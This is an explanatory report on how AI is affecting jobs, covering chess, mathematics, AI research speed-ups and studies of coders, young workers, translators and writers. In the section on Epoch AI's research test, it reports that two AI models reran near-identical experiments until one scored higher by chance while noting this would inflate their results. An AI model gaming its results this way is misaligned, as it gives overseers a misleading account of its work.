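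The history of the tractor does not fit that contrast. In 1915 a tractor could plough well but was useless among growing crops, so horses and engines were far from perfect substitutes. Engineers then made tractors that could do the remaining work. Tabarrok accepts that something similar could happen to people if robots improved quickly while AI's contribution to other technology stalled. He also accepts that people can produce more and still earn less if the price of what they make falls far enough.

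His second reason is that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and equipment. Farmers still make a living although food has become cheap, because machinery lets each of them produce much more. But horses also gained from investment, as the canals show, and engines still replaced them once they could do the whole job. Farmers gained from the tractor because it needed a driver. People will gain from AI in the same way only while an investor earns more by equipping a worker than by buying a machine that works alone.

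The third reason, about spending, seems to me the strongest.

 

As AI makes some things nearly free, people will have more to spend on whatever remains hard to automate. Google search made office workers far more productive, and they spent the gains on things like restaurant meals and healthcare. Owners of AI would also pay for human services, and some buyers would prefer a person even if a machine did the job as well.

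Horses kept a few jobs of that kind, such as racing and pony rides, but these employ only a small fraction of the number of horses that once worked. People probably want human teachers, carers and performers much more than they want horses. Nobody knows how many jobs that preference would support if machines could do everything else.

Tabarrok also expects people to "step up into many more levels of abstraction", until everyone is running a research laboratory or a company staffed by AI. This repeats the argument that workers move to higher-level work, and it assumes that a person in charge adds something to what the AI does.

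### How long people could help a chess computer

In chess, people directing computers stopped adding much within about two decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov then promoted a form of chess in which players could consult computers. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They used three ordinary computers and beat grandmasters who also had computer help. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the computer could matter more than the strength of either the player or the computer.

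For years, commentators cited that result as a model for human work, while chess programs kept improving. By the late 2010s, a person who overruled the best programs in a normal game was more likely to introduce a mistake than to correct one.

Chess ratings show why such a partnership may not last. A player rated 191 points above an opponent should score about 75 per cent. Jones estimates that computers have gained about 50 points a year. At that rate, a program goes from scoring 25 per cent against a given player to scoring 75 per cent in under eight years.

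Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so a program can learn by playing millions of games against itself. Most jobs lack such a clear measure of success. Professional chess players also still earn a living because spectators want to watch people compete.

### Whether AI now does higher-level work

Mathematics resembles chess in that a computer can check a fully written-out proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes independent computer checks of all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

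*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge was already trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right version of the full problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude made a suggestion about the structure of the argument that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. So a person still chose the problem and the approach, but the machine supplied some of the central ideas as well as the routine work.

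The proof also gave people the new task of explaining it to others, but AI is already doing some of that work. Rubinstein has begun a 265-page guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems, though it still takes the hardest part of the argument from the computer-checked version.

Few people expected the result so soon. In July, forecasts on the site Metaculus put a proof in the 2040s, and shortly before the announcement they put it in about 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters do not keep their predictions up to date. Even so, a mathematician planning a career in July would have had little warning.

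AI is also speeding up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check the speed estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

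Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from computing power for training, so methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of the speed of labour, so labour must be four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. Both figures are uncertain, since the first comes from a simple model and the second from people judging their own productivity.

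Accounts of who directs this research differ. *Technical primer*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, explains that AI proposes and tests ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. Both can be true if the few decisions left to people are the important ones, since choosing a research programme and choosing the next experiment each count as one decision.

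AI does much worse when it has to run a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 thousands of dollars' worth of computing time each to invent a new way of training models. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

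Both models also repeated nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and both noted in their records that this would inflate the results. People therefore had to check everything. Newer models, whose training data probably described the human method, did better but still did not match it. The test covered only one invention, so it can't show how often AI would succeed with others.

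*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar finding from two case studies. Agents worked for six days on the main question of an unpublished paper and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The difficulty extends beyond research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

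## What employment data show since generative AI

AI still does badly at running whole research projects, but employers may need fewer people as soon as it can do part of the work. Many employers have had such tools since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers have looked for effects in payroll records, online CVs, job advertisements and government surveys, and have found little change in total employment. The clearest losses are among people at the start of their careers, though researchers disagree about how much AI contributed to these losses.

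### Programmers and developers in the official counts

Software is a good place to look first. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) chose it for their argument about AI and jobs because AI's abilities are more advanced there than in other professions.

American statistics divide most software work between two occupations, software developers and computer programmers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*, developers design the software, and programmers turn those designs into code, which they then test and correct.

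| | Computer programmers | Software developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | 109,870 (May 2024) | 1,687,890 (May 2025) |
| Median yearly pay | $98,670 (May 2024) | $135,980 (May 2025) |
| Official ten-year forecast | Down 6% (2024–34) | Up 10.2% (2025–35) |

All these figures are Bureau data republished by other sites. The programmer count is from bls-wages.pages.dev's *Computer Programmers salary*, and the developer figures are from officeblues' *Software Developers* and WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook*. The pay gap remains when both figures are from the same year. In May 2024, median pay for developers and software testers together was $131,450, a third more than for programmers.

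The Bureau expects fewer programmers because companies will use AI and other tools to automate repetitive coding, and because developers will take over some of the more skilled programming. This looks like a small-scale example of the shift to higher-level work, with the lower-level occupation shrinking and the higher-level one growing. The Bureau also says that some programmers become developers as they gain experience, but we can't tell from its totals how much of the decline in programmers comes from such moves.

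Job titles explain part of the difference too. Data USA's *Computer programmers*, which uses people's own descriptions of their jobs in the census, counts 297,506 programmers in 2024. The Bureau's widest count for that year, which includes the self-employed, is 121,200, so employers must give other job titles to well over half of the people who call themselves programmers. Data USA's total fell by 30 per cent between 2018, when it was 427,639, and 2024, but more than half of that period came before ChatGPT.

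In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, avoid the problem by grouping programmers, developers and a few similar occupations as "coders". They examined whether growth in coder employment changed after ChatGPT's release. To do this, they had to separate changes specific to coders from declines in the industries that employ them. Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers, 100 of them coders, and shrinks to 900 workers. If coder jobs fell at the same rate as total employment, 90 would remain. If only 80 remain, the additional loss of 10 jobs is due to something specific to coders.

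The number of coders has kept growing since ChatGPT's release but, after this adjustment, about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before. The slowdown is specific to coding work, but anything else that hit coders in particular after late 2022 would produce the same result. The method also leaves out any new jobs that cheaper software creates in other occupations.

Job advertisements show a sharper fall, but its timing casts doubt on AI as the cause. Lodefalk (2026) begins with a widely shared chart in which US job openings across all occupations fall by more than 30 per cent after November 2022 while share prices rise by more than 70 per cent. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a study in which advertisements fell further in occupations exposed to AI, but the fall began in 2022, when hardly any employers could have been reacting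 to ChatGPT. Raymond and Dillon's study of firms that adopted Copilot is better evidence about software, because it measures hiring and compares firms over the same period.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most widely discussed evidence of job losses. It uses records up to June 2026 from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Payrolls have an advantage over job advertisements because AI makes advertisements so easy to produce that employers may post vacancies they have less intention of filling.

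Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow the same firms, which together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, each month from January 2021. They divide occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compare workers of different ages within each group.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed groups therefore had 19 per cent fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the rest (89 rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it has continued to widen. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the most exposed groups rose by about 10 per cent.

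The type of AI use also matters. Anthropic publishes figures on whether people ask Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. In occupations where people mostly ask AI to do the task, young workers' employment fell by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of such use. It did not fall in this way where people mostly ask AI for help.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as early indicators and not as proof of what AI caused. Their own checks suggest two reasons for caution.

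Without adjusting for education, young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that estimate to 9 points. In a second sample of firms, the estimate drops to 6 points and could be due to chance. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduate occupations. But language models are good at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

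From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in a large government survey. The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points, and disagree most about education, health and public administration. The decline is therefore well supported for white-collar firms but not for the whole economy. Some of the missing young workers may also have found jobs at new or small companies, which the ADP sample largely leaves out.

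### Junior jobs at firms that adopted AI

An occupation can be exposed to AI even if few of its employers use it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, look at employers instead. Their data, updated in May 2026, come from the online CVs of about 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised a job to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up 3.7 per cent of the firms but 16 per cent of the jobs.

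Junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI and at other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 per cent lower than at the other firms. Senior employment continued its earlier upward trend. Hosseini and Lichtinger found the same pattern when they compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hit both equally. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in the adopters' advertisements for junior jobs.

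The study does not support the idea that juniors are moving up to senior work. Tasks typical of senior jobs did not measurably shift into junior job descriptions, and promotions rose only slightly.

Firms that chose to adopt AI may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring. The decline also began surprisingly soon, in early 2023, when the tools could do far less than they can now. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If those employers expected too much, some of the hiring may come back.

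The loss is also small compared with the whole labour market. The adopters employed 16 per cent of all workers. If they employed the same share of juniors, a 9 per cent fall in their junior jobs would equal about 1.4 per cent of all junior jobs. Other firms may have hired some of the people the adopters turned away.

### Studies that find little change

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2023 and 2024, all in 11 occupations exposed to AI. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how these changed for workers and workplaces that used chatbots and for those that did not.

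They found no effect on either. A later summary of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* rules out a change larger than 2 per cent after two years, even for heavy users and people in early-career jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) report in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that most employers in these occupations had chatbot initiatives and that workers said the tools made them more productive, so a lack of interest in AI does not explain the findings.

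Evidence on the American workforce as a whole is similar. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* presents a 2025 report from the Budget Lab at Yale, which tracks how workers are distributed among occupations. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations most exposed to it should have lost workers to the others. The Budget Lab found that this distribution stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed workers and 0.85 for the least exposed.

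These national figures are compatible with a large fall in junior hiring, because young workers are a small part of the workforce. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the ADP sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11 per cent fall among those workers removes about 0.6 per cent of all the jobs in the sample, which would barely show in a measure of the whole workforce.

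Unemployment rates by occupation also exclude people who have never had a job, because the survey behind them classifies unemployed people by their last job. A computer science graduate who can't find a first job therefore doesn't raise the unemployment rate for developers.

Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study covers early-career jobs separately, so its results are harder to reconcile with the ADP records. They can't simply have looked too early, because the gap in the ADP data was already large by 2024. Danish employers may have responded differently, or comparing workplaces may miss a reluctance to hire that affects those that use AI and those that don't. The ADP sample may also exaggerate what happened in the United States. The American government survey found a gap of 2 points, which is closer to the Danish result than to ADP's.

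### Interest rates, over-hiring, taxes and offshoring

Several other things happened to employers at about the same time as ChatGPT, and any of them could have reduced hiring.

**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates make it more expensive to expand, and a firm that stops expanding hires fewer beginners. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates are mostly not the ones most exposed to AI. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to rates, their 18-point estimate barely changed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) conclude in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates affect employment overall but are a poor explanation for the extra decline among beginners.

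Their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate increases hurt office work. The timing is stronger evidence, because the gap continued to widen after rates stopped rising and later fell.

Over-hiring during the pandemic accounts for a good part of the decline. Many companies that sold software and online services hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards. Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the earlier rise and were complete by November 2022. The other 17 came later and left relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level.

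Over-hiring by technology companies can't explain those 17 points on its own, because the result is similar when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations. News about layoffs at famous companies can also give a misleading picture of coders' employment. Crane and Soto find that about 40 per cent of coders work in computer systems design, an industry made up largely of contractors.

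**Tax rules.** From 2022, American firms could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they spent the money. They had to spread the cost of domestic work over five years, with only a tenth deductible in the first. A firm that had $1 million in sales and spent it all on developers would have made no profit but owed $189,000, which is 21 per cent of the $900,000 it could not deduct that year. That bill could easily have stopped a small software company from hiring.

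The tax rule gave firms much less reason to stop hiring customer service staff or receptionists, whose work is exposed to AI but is not research. Congress also restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, and the employment gap between young workers in AI-exposed jobs and other young workers kept growing for at least another year.

**Offshoring and remote work.** Employers can often move jobs that can be done from home to workers in cheaper countries. Remote work may also make beginners less attractive to employers, since they learn less when they don't sit beside colleagues. The occupations that suit remote work also tend to be exposed to AI, which makes the effects of remote work and AI difficult to separate.

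Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at jobs that are exposed to AI but generally have to be done on site, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in these jobs than in less exposed on-site jobs, so neither offshoring nor remote work can be the whole explanation. Researchers who used online profiles and job advertisements concluded instead that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to payroll records, exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement appears to come from the data, and nobody has settled which data are better.

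Of these four explanations, over-hiring clearly accounts for some of the decline, and remote work might account for more. A general slump in hiring fits less well, because it should have hurt young people in every kind of job. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* (2026), employment has grown more among the youngest home health aides, whose work AI can hardly do, than among older ones. AI probably caused part of the fall in junior hiring at white-collar firms, but the available studies don't show how much.

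### Customer service, translation and freelance writing

Most software still needs a developer to check it, so a better place to look for displacement is in occupations whose products customers can use almost as soon as AI generates them.

Customer service is the largest of these. If a chatbot correctly tells a customer when a parcel will arrive, no employee has to read the answer first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that early-career employment has fallen substantially in both customer support and software development, although pay in the two occupations differs widely. Customer service representatives earned $46,590 on average in May 2025, about a third of what developers earned, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

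Employment in translation and writing is harder to track because many translators and writers freelance. The Bureau's survey leaves out the self-employed, so a freelance translator whose clients all switched to AI would not show up in its figures. The survey also combines three years of employers' responses, with the May 2025 figures including some from November 2022, so a sudden fall in an occupation's employment would take time to appear in full.

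Machine translation was displacing some human work before ChatGPT. The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions between 2010 and 2023 and found that the number of translators grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. As with coders, the occupation kept growing, but it added fewer jobs than it would have without machine translation. Frey and Llanos-Paredes estimate the difference at about 28,000 jobs nationwide.

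Many translators who keep their clients now correct machine drafts, which usually pays less per word than translating from scratch. Suppose a translator used to charge 12 cents a word and translate 2,500 words a day, earning $300. If correcting drafts pays 6 cents a word, the translator has to correct 5,000 words a day to earn the same. Even if that is possible, the client then needs half as many translators for the same number of words. This is close to the invented case of the court transcribers, except that a freelance translator can lose half the work without anyone being dismissed.

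For writers, the best early evidence comes from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers who offered writing and editing with others whose services ChatGPT affected less. In the months after ChatGPT's release, the writers got about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less. Writers with good reviews or long experience fared no better. These losses are modest, but they date from 2023, and today's models write far better.

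### Jobs, incumbents and pay

The first of this report's three questions was whether occupations survive, and so far they have. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 per cent across the ADP sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Programmers are the main exception among the occupations considered here, though their decline is partly due to employers' choice of job titles.

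People who already had jobs have mostly kept them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers' employment fell because firms hired fewer of them. The rate at which young people left their jobs fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Hosseini and Lichtinger also find fewer departures among juniors at firms that adopted AI. Nearly the reverse happened when telephone exchanges switched to dialling. Many operators lost their jobs, and the next generation of young women found other work.

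A low rate of departures is not wholly good news for existing workers, since people also stay in their jobs when they can't find better ones. There may also be exceptions to the low rate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

Pay has changed less than employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023) gives developers' average pay as $132,930, against $61,900 for all workers. Three years later, the averages were $148,100 and $69,770. Developers' pay therefore rose by 11 per cent, slightly less than the 13 per cent rise for all workers. In the ADP records, basic salaries also changed similarly in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Those records leave out bonuses and shares,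 which make up a large part of some developers' pay.

Under the expertise model, pay should rise or fall depending on which tasks AI takes over. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the two effects may cancel out, or that employers are slow to change salaries. Firms can stop hiring within a week, but they rarely cut the salaries of people they want to keep.

Some direct evidence shows people moving to higher-level work. In the Danish study, employers gave workers new tasks such as overseeing AI and fitting it into existing systems. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) also reports that workers who adopted chatbots tended to move into better-paid occupations where the tools were more useful. These workers were too few to raise average earnings, and early adopters might have moved up anyway.

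### What early-career mathematicians expect

Employment records show what employers have already done, but people's plans can change quickly before any jobs are lost, as a survey of young mathematicians shows.

For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. They asked whether the chance of staying in academic mathematics had gone up or down over the previous couple of months, and 69.9 per cent said it had gone down. Almost all replied before OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems on 6 October, and well before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

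Brandenberger and colleagues warn that the survey was not a rigorous study. It spread through mailing lists and group chats, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. A lower chance of staying could also mean a fall from 90 per cent to only 85. The survey records expectations and doesn't show that any university has cut a post.

Some respondents feared that universities would see AI as a cheap alternative to young researchers. One compared $2,000 worth of AI use with a postdoctoral post at $40,000 a year, and did not trust administrators to choose well. Another thought demand for mathematicians was as likely to rise as to fall, because someone would have to keep up with what AI produced. A third expected machines to solve the problems and people to be left explaining the mathematics, which not everyone would consider higher-level work. One respondent was considering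 leaving because research done mostly with AI was less enjoyable, regardless of what happened to the number of jobs.

In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI "a fantastic tool" for mathematicians with established careers, and describes using it to prove new theorems, write software and prepare teaching notes. AI can also reduce a professor's need for students while making the professor more productive.

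### How juniors become seniors

If AI makes senior workers more productive while employers stop hiring juniors, it is unclear where future senior workers will come from, because beginners have traditionally learned by doing simpler work. Hosseini and Lichtinger give the examples of debugging code and reviewing legal documents, which AI now does well.

Part of the difficulty is who pays for training. Suppose a trainee costs a firm $80,000 a year and does routine work worth $65,000. The firm is in effect paying $15,000 a year for training, which it may recover later if the trainee stays. If AI can then do the same work for $5,000, the trainee's work is worth only that much to the firm, and the training costs $75,000 a year. A rival can also hire the trainee once the firm has paid for the training. Each firm would do better to hire senior workers trained elsewhere, but if every firm tries to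 do that, no firm will train new ones.

A short gap in hiring would do limited damage. If careers last 40 years and firms hire a fifth fewer beginners for five years, the workforce would eventually be 2.5 per cent smaller than it would have been (a fifth of five-fortieths). A permanent cut would be much more serious, but it would take decades to have its full effect, and employers would hardly notice for years because they would still have plenty of senior workers.

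The usual reply is that people can learn a profession without doing its junior jobs. Medical students train for years before they treat patients alone, and pilots practise engine failures in simulators because rehearsing them in the air would be dangerous. A software course could similarly have students find and repair faults planted in a copy of a real system. AI could make such exercises much cheaper to create and could coach each student individually.

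Schools are best at teaching written knowledge, much of which AI has also learned. In the ADP data, the number of beginners grew more slowly in occupations that rely on such knowledge. The number of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on what people learn through practice. More schooling would therefore help only if it also taught judgement, as residencies and simulators are meant to do.

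Those two examples also depend on real work and someone willing to pay for it. Medical residents treat patients under supervision, and the US government gives hospitals billions of dollars a year towards the cost. In the United States, pilots normally need 1,500 hours of flying before they can carry passengers for an airline. Simulators count for only a small part of that, so many pilots build up their hours by teaching or doing other junior flying jobs. Regulators require this training in both professions, but software has no equivalent requirement, so a company can put anyone in charge of its code.

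One young mathematician in the October survey proposed a cheaper solution, which is to keep giving students small projects that AI could do. That respondent's first paper came from a tedious calculation an older student needed, and the older student became a lasting mentor. A university can choose to do this because training people is part of its purpose. A company would have to pay a beginner to do slowly what AI could do almost for free, though it might accept the expense if it expected a shortage of senior workers.

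AI may also help beginners learn on the job. Hosseini and Lichtinger note that experiments have consistently found the largest productivity gains among less experienced workers. But a junior who finishes a task faster with AI may not have learned to do it or to notice the AI's mistakes.

Employers also have to guess what senior workers will be doing by the time today's beginners have ten years' experience. A firm that expects AI to do senior work by then has no reason to pay for training now. If it is wrong, it will need workers with that much experience and have no quick way to train them.
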